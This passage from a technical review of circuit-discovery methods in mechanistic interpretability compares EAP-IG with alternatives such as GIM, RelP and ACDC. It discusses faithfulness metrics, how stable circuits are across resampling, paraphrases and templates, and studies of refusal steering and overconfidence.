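1. It recomputes each attention softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. With weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, a temperature of 2 raises the smallest to 0.09. The gradient then reflects what would happen if attention moved away from both of the dominant positions.
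2. It holds the scaling factor in layer normalisation fixed, so that the remaining components do not appear to compensate for a missing one.
3. It halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. This corrects the doubling in the earlier query–key example.

On the public test set, GIM has an average CPR of 2.13, against 1.56 for EAP-IG-inputs, and scores higher in all eleven model-task combinations. The largest gap is on multiple choice in Qwen-2.5, where GIM scores 2.47 and EAP-IG-inputs 1.16. The hybrid ensemble scores 1.22 there, even though it also trains a mask. GIM needs no intermediate points between the prompts, so it avoids the main source of computation in EAP-IG.

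GIM is only about as good as EAP-IG on CMD. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be better at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, which matters for CPR but not for a ranking by absolute score. They also acknowledge that halving the gradient is crude for a single edge. A component may feed mainly into the query and hardly into the key, so there is little double counting to correct.

Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, is another alternative that needs about as much compute as plain EAP. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, its scores had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with close to zero for attribution patching.

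So EAP-IG-inputs is no longer the best method on CPR, but no successor has clearly beaten it on CMD.

### The failure on sequence copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC for its main experiments and explains the choice with a comparison to EAP-IG in four Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79–99%.

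The task is to copy from an earlier sequence. The prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should predict the target word. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with other random words, so there is no pattern to continue.

*MIB*'s published tables do not include ACDC, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But they give very different impressions of EAP-IG, partly because the tests differ in several ways.

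Accuracy is a much stricter measure than logit difference because it requires the target to have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, whereas logit difference compares only two answers. Suppose the full model gives the right answer a logit of 15, a particular wrong answer 10, and every other token at most 12. A circuit that gives the right answer 14 and the wrong one 9 preserves the difference of 5, but if it also gives an unrelated word 14.5, its accuracy on that prompt is 0. A circuit can therefore be perfectly faithful by *MIB*'s measure and never produce the right answer.

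The circuits were also fairly small. ACDC kept about 12% of the edges in the 160-million-parameter model and 3% in the largest. In *MIB*, circuits with at most 10% of the edges have a combined weight of only 0.15, so a method can fail at these sizes and still get a respectable score. This cannot be the full explanation, because EAP-IG's CMD on IOI is between 0.01 and 0.04, and it would have been at least 0.07 if all its circuits with up to 5% of the edges had failed completely.

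The matched circuit size also favours ACDC. The researchers tried eleven thresholds and, for each model, chose one that gave ACDC a good balance of size and KL divergence. They then limited EAP-IG to the same number of edges. It would be more informative to report how many edges EAP-IG needs to reach, say, 80% of the accuracy.

This study's graph also differs because it gives each attention head a single input instead of separate queries, keys and values. This follows from the edge counts. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, which has 11,611 edges with one input per head. Pythia runs the heads and the MLP of a layer in parallel, which removes 144 edges and leaves the 11,467 in this study. A combined edge adds the gradients through all three inputs, so effects can cancel or be counted twice. Copying depends on heads that compare queries with keys, so combining the inputs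 is a plausible source of error.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes low faithfulness to top-n selection, which can leave the chosen edges disconnected. Copying is particularly vulnerable because it usually needs one head that records the preceding word and another that uses this record to find what came next. Losing the link between them can ruin the prediction even if most of the other edges are right.

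The overlap between the circuits fits that explanation, because the EAP and EAP-IG circuits do much worse than ACDC's despite sharing many of the same edges. Their Jaccard index with ACDC's circuits was 0.28 to 0.60, which means that circuits of equal size shared between 44% and 75% of their edges. ACDC avoids the problem by testing each edge after it has already removed others. Using the greedy search from Hanna and colleagues to select edges by their EAP-IG scores would show how much of the gap comes from disconnected edges.

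Some published figures are also inflated relative to these because the tests kept extra connections. If a circuit contains one edge from a head, "source-level" evaluation leaves all of that head's outgoing edges clean. In this study, keeping these extra edges raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, so a high faithfulness score from source-level evaluation is weak evidence that the selected edges are enough.

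ACDC's better circuits took a lot of compute. The whole extraction, including 75 circuits and the threshold search, used about 736 GPU-hours. EAP-IG remains attractive for larger models, but the result is a good reason to check whether a circuit produces the right answer as well as whether it preserves a difference between two logits.

### Explaining refusal steering

Researchers have also used EAP-IG on behaviours less clearly defined than the standard tasks. Cheng and colleagues used it to study which parts of a model pass on the effect of a steering vector that makes the model refuse requests or comply with them. The prompts are the same with and without steering, so they treated the steered run as the clean input and the unsteered run as the corrupted one.

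Cheng and colleagues compute a separate score at each position in the response because refusals are whole passages, while the usual tasks need only one token. The metric is the logit of the token the steered model prefers minus the logit of the token the unsteered model prefers. They skip positions where the two models agree and average over the rest.

The edge counts include only edges from the steering layer onwards, because activations before it are identical in both runs. The table shows the sizes of the circuits that reached the target of 0.85 faithfulness.

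| Model | Edges from the steering layer on | Edges in circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Random circuits of twice the size had a faithfulness below 0.10, so keeping a tenth of the edges does not by itself explain the result. The edges outside the circuit had almost no effect by themselves. The shares are calculated without the earlier layers, which makes them look large next to the usual 1–2%. Under the same rules, all of Gemma 2 would have about 50,600 edges, and the circuit would contain 1.8% of them.

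Faithfulness here is an average over individual tokens, and the test supplies the preceding part of the steered response at each position. It does not measure how often the circuit would produce a refusal if it generated the whole response itself.

The scores led to a prediction that Cheng and colleagues could test without EAP-IG. Almost none of the highest-scoring edges went into queries or keys, which suggests that steering changes what the heads copy much more than where they attend. Saturated attention can also produce low query and key scores, so this evidence was not enough. When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores at their unsteered values, steering performance fell by only 8.83%. This result supports the explanation better than the circuit's faithfulness score does, because it does not depend on accurate gradients.

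### Locating overconfidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of inflated confidence in the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model first answers a factual question and then rates its confidence from 0 to 99. The clean prompt contains the model's own wrong answer, which the corrupted prompt replaces with the true one.

A confidence rating has no single correct token, so the metric is the average logit of six numbers from 70 to 99 minus the average logit of six numbers from 0 to 30. Changes in this metric between the two prompts correlated with changes in stated confidence at 0.82 in Qwen2.5 and 0.73 in Llama 3.2.

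With five-step EAP-IG, circuits reached 70% faithfulness at about 2,000 to 3,000 edges, and faithfulness levelled off above 85% in larger circuits. The 3,000-edge circuits contain less than 0.6% of Qwen2.5's 527,743 edges and less than 0.5% of Llama 3.2's 693,267. Removing those edges from the full model lowered the metric by 74–79%, so the remaining edges could only partly compensate.

Zhao and colleagues found these circuits using only wrong answers for which inserting the truth sharply reduced the model's confidence, because including cases with the opposite response could make gradients cancel. The circuits' high faithfulness may therefore not extend to overconfidence on other questions.

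The highest-scoring components also needed separate checks. Several early MLPs ranked near the top in Llama 3.2 but had no effect when Zhao and colleagues patched them individually. They conclude that these MLPs only relay information. However, they patched only the final token position, where the two prompts contain the same token and early layers have had little chance to move information about the answer there. An early MLP could be important at the answer's own position without changing the result of this test.

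Zhao and colleagues then intervened on the ten highest-scoring components over the whole dataset, including questions they had not used to find the circuit. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best setting reduced this error from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama 3.2.

The components clearly affect the models' stated confidence. A low calibration error would not show that the models had become better at recognising their mistakes, because a model that always stated its average accuracy would have a calibration error of zero. Neither this study nor the one on refusal shows that EAP-IG found a better circuit than ACDC or GIM would have, but both used its scores to choose interventions that they could test directly.

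## Whether the same circuit comes back

A circuit can be faithful on one set of prompts and still change when someone repeats the search with new prompts or slightly different settings. This happens often with the EAP methods, partly because the scores are noisy and partly because the model uses different connections on different prompts.

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, as in the CEAP tests. The circuits {A, B, C, D} and {B, C, D, E} share three of the five edges found in either, so their index is 0.6, although each contains three quarters of the other's edges. If two circuits of equal size have an index of J, each contains a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of the other's edges, which is 89% for an index of 0.8 and about half for 0.33.

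The index is hard to interpret when the circuits differ in size. If a 7-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 448-edge one, the index is only 7/448, or about 0.016. It also counts every edge equally, so replacing two negligible edges lowers it as much as replacing the two most important ones.

### New samples and new wordings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, a study that first appeared in October 2025, repeated EAP-IG searches on IOI, SVA and Greater-Than. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model, and changed the data in three ways:

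- Bootstrap resampling draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others drop out. They did this 100 times.
- New datasets come from the same prompt generator.
- Paraphrases reword the prompts. They did not paraphrase SVA, because its prompts are so simple.

The table shows the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
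|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Bootstrap resampling changed the circuits most. This is surprising, because a bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a new dataset of the same size, so the first two columns should be similar. On IOI in Llama, the circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts after bootstrapping but on 15% with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap, so something else probably differed between the two experiments.

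The perfect score for SVA in GPT-2 small means little, because its circuits appear to contain a single edge. The Llama circuits are also tiny. In the comparison of settings described below, the circuits for the instruction-tuned model have 3 to 33 edges. That model has about 387,000 edges if they are counted as in GPT-2 small, so even the largest circuit keeps less than 0.01% of them, whereas Hanna and colleagues were aiming for 1–2%. The results therefore do not show how stable Llama circuits of a more usual size would be.

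### Why the edges change

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also measured how much each edge's score varies from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often about half the mean with exact patching, but often exceeded the mean with EAP. Exact patching has no approximation error, so its variation reflects real differences between prompts. EAP's variation also includes approximation error, which differs from prompt to prompt.

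They conclude that the signal is often weaker than the noise, but this applies to a single prompt. Averaging over n independent prompts divides the relative error by √n. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the relative error to about 3%. That is precise enough to distinguish a score of 10 from a score of 5, but not 1.00 from 0.99. Most changes to the circuit are therefore likely to occur near the cut-off, where many edges have similar scores.

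Circuits can share a stable core even when their average overlap is low, as with the Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small. Across 330 circuits found with various settings, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared at all, and half of those appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits. But the edge from the layer-10 MLP to the logits appeared in 91.5%, and the edge from the layer-9 MLP to the layer-10 MLP in 89.1%. Both MLPs belong to the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had worked out by hand.

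### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues next kept the data fixed and compared seven configurations of the EAP methods in Llama Instruct. For each task, they measured how much each circuit overlapped with the "median circuit" of the seven.

For Greater-Than, the reference circuit was found using EAP-IG-inputs, with mean activations as the baseline and scores summed over prompts. Using corrupted prompts as the baseline and the median score instead of the sum produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the reference was 0.086. The two circuits have 28 and 10 edges and share three. Circuits of these sizes can have an index of at most 10/28, or 0.36.

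Most of this change came from using the median. With corrupted prompts and summed scores, the circuit has 16 edges, and its overlap of 0.571 with the reference means that all 16 are among the reference's 28. The median-based circuit shares at most three edges with this one, an overlap of at most 3/23, or 0.13, although the two methods differ only in how they combine scores. Taking the median discards edges that matter on only a minority of prompts. An edge that scores 10 on two of five prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 4 but a median of 0.

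On IOI, the paper reports an overlap of 0.071 between EAP-IG-inputs and the clean–corrupted average, which uses only the gradients at the two real prompts. The two circuits also differ in how they combine scores, because the EAP-IG-inputs reference again uses the median and the clean–corrupted circuit uses the sum. Even when both circuits come from EAP-IG-inputs, changing the median to the sum leaves an overlap of only 0.182. The low overlap may therefore not conflict with the earlier finding by Hanna and colleagues that the two scores usually give similarly faithful circuits.

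Four other results compare the two scores with all other settings fixed. The numbers of shared edges follow from the circuit sizes and overlaps in the paper. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Edges, EAP-IG-inputs | Edges, clean–corrupted | Shared | Jaccard | Circuit errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 20 | 19 | 16 | 0.70 | 0.11 and 0.11 |
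| IOI, Llama | 7 | 448 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.65 and 0.59 |
| SVA, Llama | 26 | 16 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 25 | 16 | 15 | 0.58 | 0.75 and 0.76 |

In GPT-2 small, the model Hanna and colleagues used, the two scores find mostly the same edges. The lowest index in the table comes entirely from the difference in size.

Méloux and colleagues also replaced the corrupted prompts with clean prompts that had random noise added to their embeddings. The circuits found in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap was most variable at an amplitude of about 0.2. Changing the noise strength also changes the baseline, so some of this change would remain even with exact scores.

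### Different circuits with the same score

The two IOI circuits with an overlap of 0.071 are equally unfaithful, each with an error of 0.69. Three more of the seven configurations, whose circuits have 3 to 12 edges, have the same error and the same KL divergence to two digits. The simplest explanation is that none of these circuits has much effect, so the model's output stays close to the corrupted run. The differences between them are not evidence that the model has several working mechanisms.

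Two different circuits can also both be faithful, for example when the model has two parallel routes and either is enough to produce the behaviour. Corrupting the first circuit's edges in an otherwise clean model tests for this. If the behaviour persists, the model has another route. Two faithful circuits may instead share all the important edges and differ only in weak ones, which matters much less.

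Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data could not single out one circuit. Their experiments measure instability, which could result from non-identifiability, small samples or inaccurate gradients.

### Different sentence patterns, different circuits

Wu and colleagues found that circuits can differ because prompts use different templates, or sentence patterns, and better estimates would not remove this variation. They used CEAP, whose circuits vary less under resampling than EAP-IG's, to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 SVA prompts. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Noise in the scores would have lowered the overlap within groups too.

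One pair of prompts suggests why. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the corrupted prompt changes the second word, so attention heads must carry the noun's number to the end of the sentence. In "The teachers the parent", the corrupted prompt changes the last word, so the information is already at the end. The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164, a Jaccard index of 0.126. Wu and colleagues do not test whether the position of the changed word separates the two groups in general.

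They also tested each circuit on the other sentence, using probability difference as the metric:

| Sentence | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like…" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The last value, −0.224, may only mean that the borrowed circuit had little effect. A circuit that does nothing reproduces the corrupted run, where the SVA metric is usually negative, and the table omits the corrupted value for this sentence. Wu and colleagues conclude instead that the circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction. On either reading, the circuit does not transfer to this sentence.

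Mixing templates can make a real difference between prompts look like sampling noise. Suppose edge P scores 10 on one template and 0 on another, while edge Q does the reverse. P ranks higher if 52% of the sample uses the first template, and Q ranks higher if 48% does. Neither ranking accurately describes how the model handles either template.

Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Their SVA result is more encouraging. The 30 templates formed only two groups, so a model could use far fewer circuits than there are ways to phrase the task. Overlap was also fairly high for IOI and Greater-Than in the paraphrasing results, which do not cover SVA.

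Training a sparse model, with most of its weights set to zero, did not merge the circuits for different templates into one. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with similar test loss. Making the sparse models even sparser raised the overlap between templates, but it raised the overlap between unrelated tasks by a similar amount.

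### Large errors on single prompts

Miller and colleagues found that a circuit with good average faithfulness can score very badly on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues reply that many of these extreme scores come from the formula, which divides by the difference between the full model's clean and corrupted metrics. When this difference is close to zero, even a small error produces an extreme score.

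Take a circuit with these results on two prompts:

| | Full model's difference | Circuit's difference | Faithfulness | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 21 | 0.20 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.30 |

The circuit is closer to the model on the first prompt, but its faithfulness score there is far worse. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, where prompts with a small full-model difference tended to have worse normalised scores but smaller absolute gaps. On one SVA prompt, faithfulness was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1 for a circuit with 31 edges, but about 80 away from it for a larger circuit.

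Part of the pattern comes from the circuits. When the model responds weakly to a prompt, importance is spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the total importance.

Wu and colleagues recommend averaging the differences before dividing, as Hanna and colleagues do. In the example this gives 0.71 / 0.81 = 0.88, whereas averaging the two faithfulness scores gives 10.8. The recommended measure is more stable, but errors can cancel. The circuit overshoots by 0.20 on one prompt and falls short by 0.30 on the other, which leaves a total error of only 0.10. Also reporting the average absolute gap, here 0.25, would reveal both errors.

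### Consistent but not specific

A circuit can also be repeatable because it contains components the model needs for almost everything. In a May 2026 study, Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They selected nodes instead of edges, keeping the top 10% of heads and MLPs for each of 1,000 prompts. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half the prompts.

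They measured reuse and the specificity gap. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in the model's accuracy on a task when they remove that task's circuit, minus the average drop when they remove another task's circuit.

| Units and method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
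| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

EAP-IG's component circuits were highly consistent, but removing one task's circuit did almost as much damage to another task as removing that task's own circuit. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks but changed almost completely from prompt to prompt.

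MLPs explain much of the first result. In the two Gemma 2 models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits. The 2-billion-parameter model has only 26 MLPs, and 10% of its components is about 23. If two circuits each contain 22 of the 26 MLPs, they must share at least 18, so their MLPs overlap by at least 18/26, or 0.69, whatever the tasks are.

The scoring method also mattered more than the task. Component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. This is strong evidence against treating a list of EAP-IG's top components as a description of one task. It is weaker evidence against edge circuits, because two tasks can use the same MLPs through different connections.

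### A search built on paraphrases

The search in *Beyond Patching*, which needs no corrupted prompts, also aims for circuits that stay the same when the wording changes. The method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, still uses a loss that compares right and wrong answers, and it works in three steps:

1. For each of 100 examples, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on five paraphrases, and average the five.
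2. In each layer, separately for attention and MLPs, use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which these 100 gradients lie. Keep enough directions to account for 95% of their total squared length.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by multiplying the consistency of its layer's gradients by its own share of the retained directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

Consistency is the length of the average gradient when each gradient is scaled to length 1 before averaging. It is 1 if all the gradients point the same way, 0.71 for two at right angles, and 0 for two that point in opposite directions.

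On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method's ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit found by hand, as did EAP-IG's top ten. It did worse further down the ranking. Its average precision, which rewards placing all 26 heads near the top, was 0.694, compared with 0.86–0.89 for the EAP methods. It ranked the heads that copy the name higher than EAP-IG did, but missed more of the heads that detect the repetition. In Pythia-160M, it kept up with the EAP methods on six of twelve tasks.

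The case for greater consistency comes mainly from the method's design. *Beyond Patching* does not test whether its circuits overlap more across phrasings than EAP-IG's do. Using more paraphrases did not improve the IOI ranking, as average precision was 0.677 with two and 0.651 with fifteen. The method also ranks components rather than edges, so it can't replace EAP-IG when the connections between components matter.

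### Separating noise from real differences

Three checks help to find out why circuits differ:

- Use more prompts. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, so a disagreement that persists has another cause.
- Run exact patching on the same samples, at least in a small model. If its circuits agree and EAP-IG's do not, the gradient estimates are to blame.
- Search each template separately. If circuits agree within templates but not between them, the model probably handles the templates differently, and a pooled average will hide this.

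Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In their bootstrap results, only the apparent one-edge circuit reaches that minimum. A circuit that is nearly the same for every task can also reach it easily, so the report should include the overlap with circuits for unrelated tasks.

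Publishing how often each edge appears is more informative than publishing one circuit, because the frequencies show which edges form the stable core. Readers also need the circuit's size after pruning, its faithfulness on new prompts, and every setting that can change the result: the metric, the baseline, the sampling points, and the rules for combining scores over prompts and for selecting edges.
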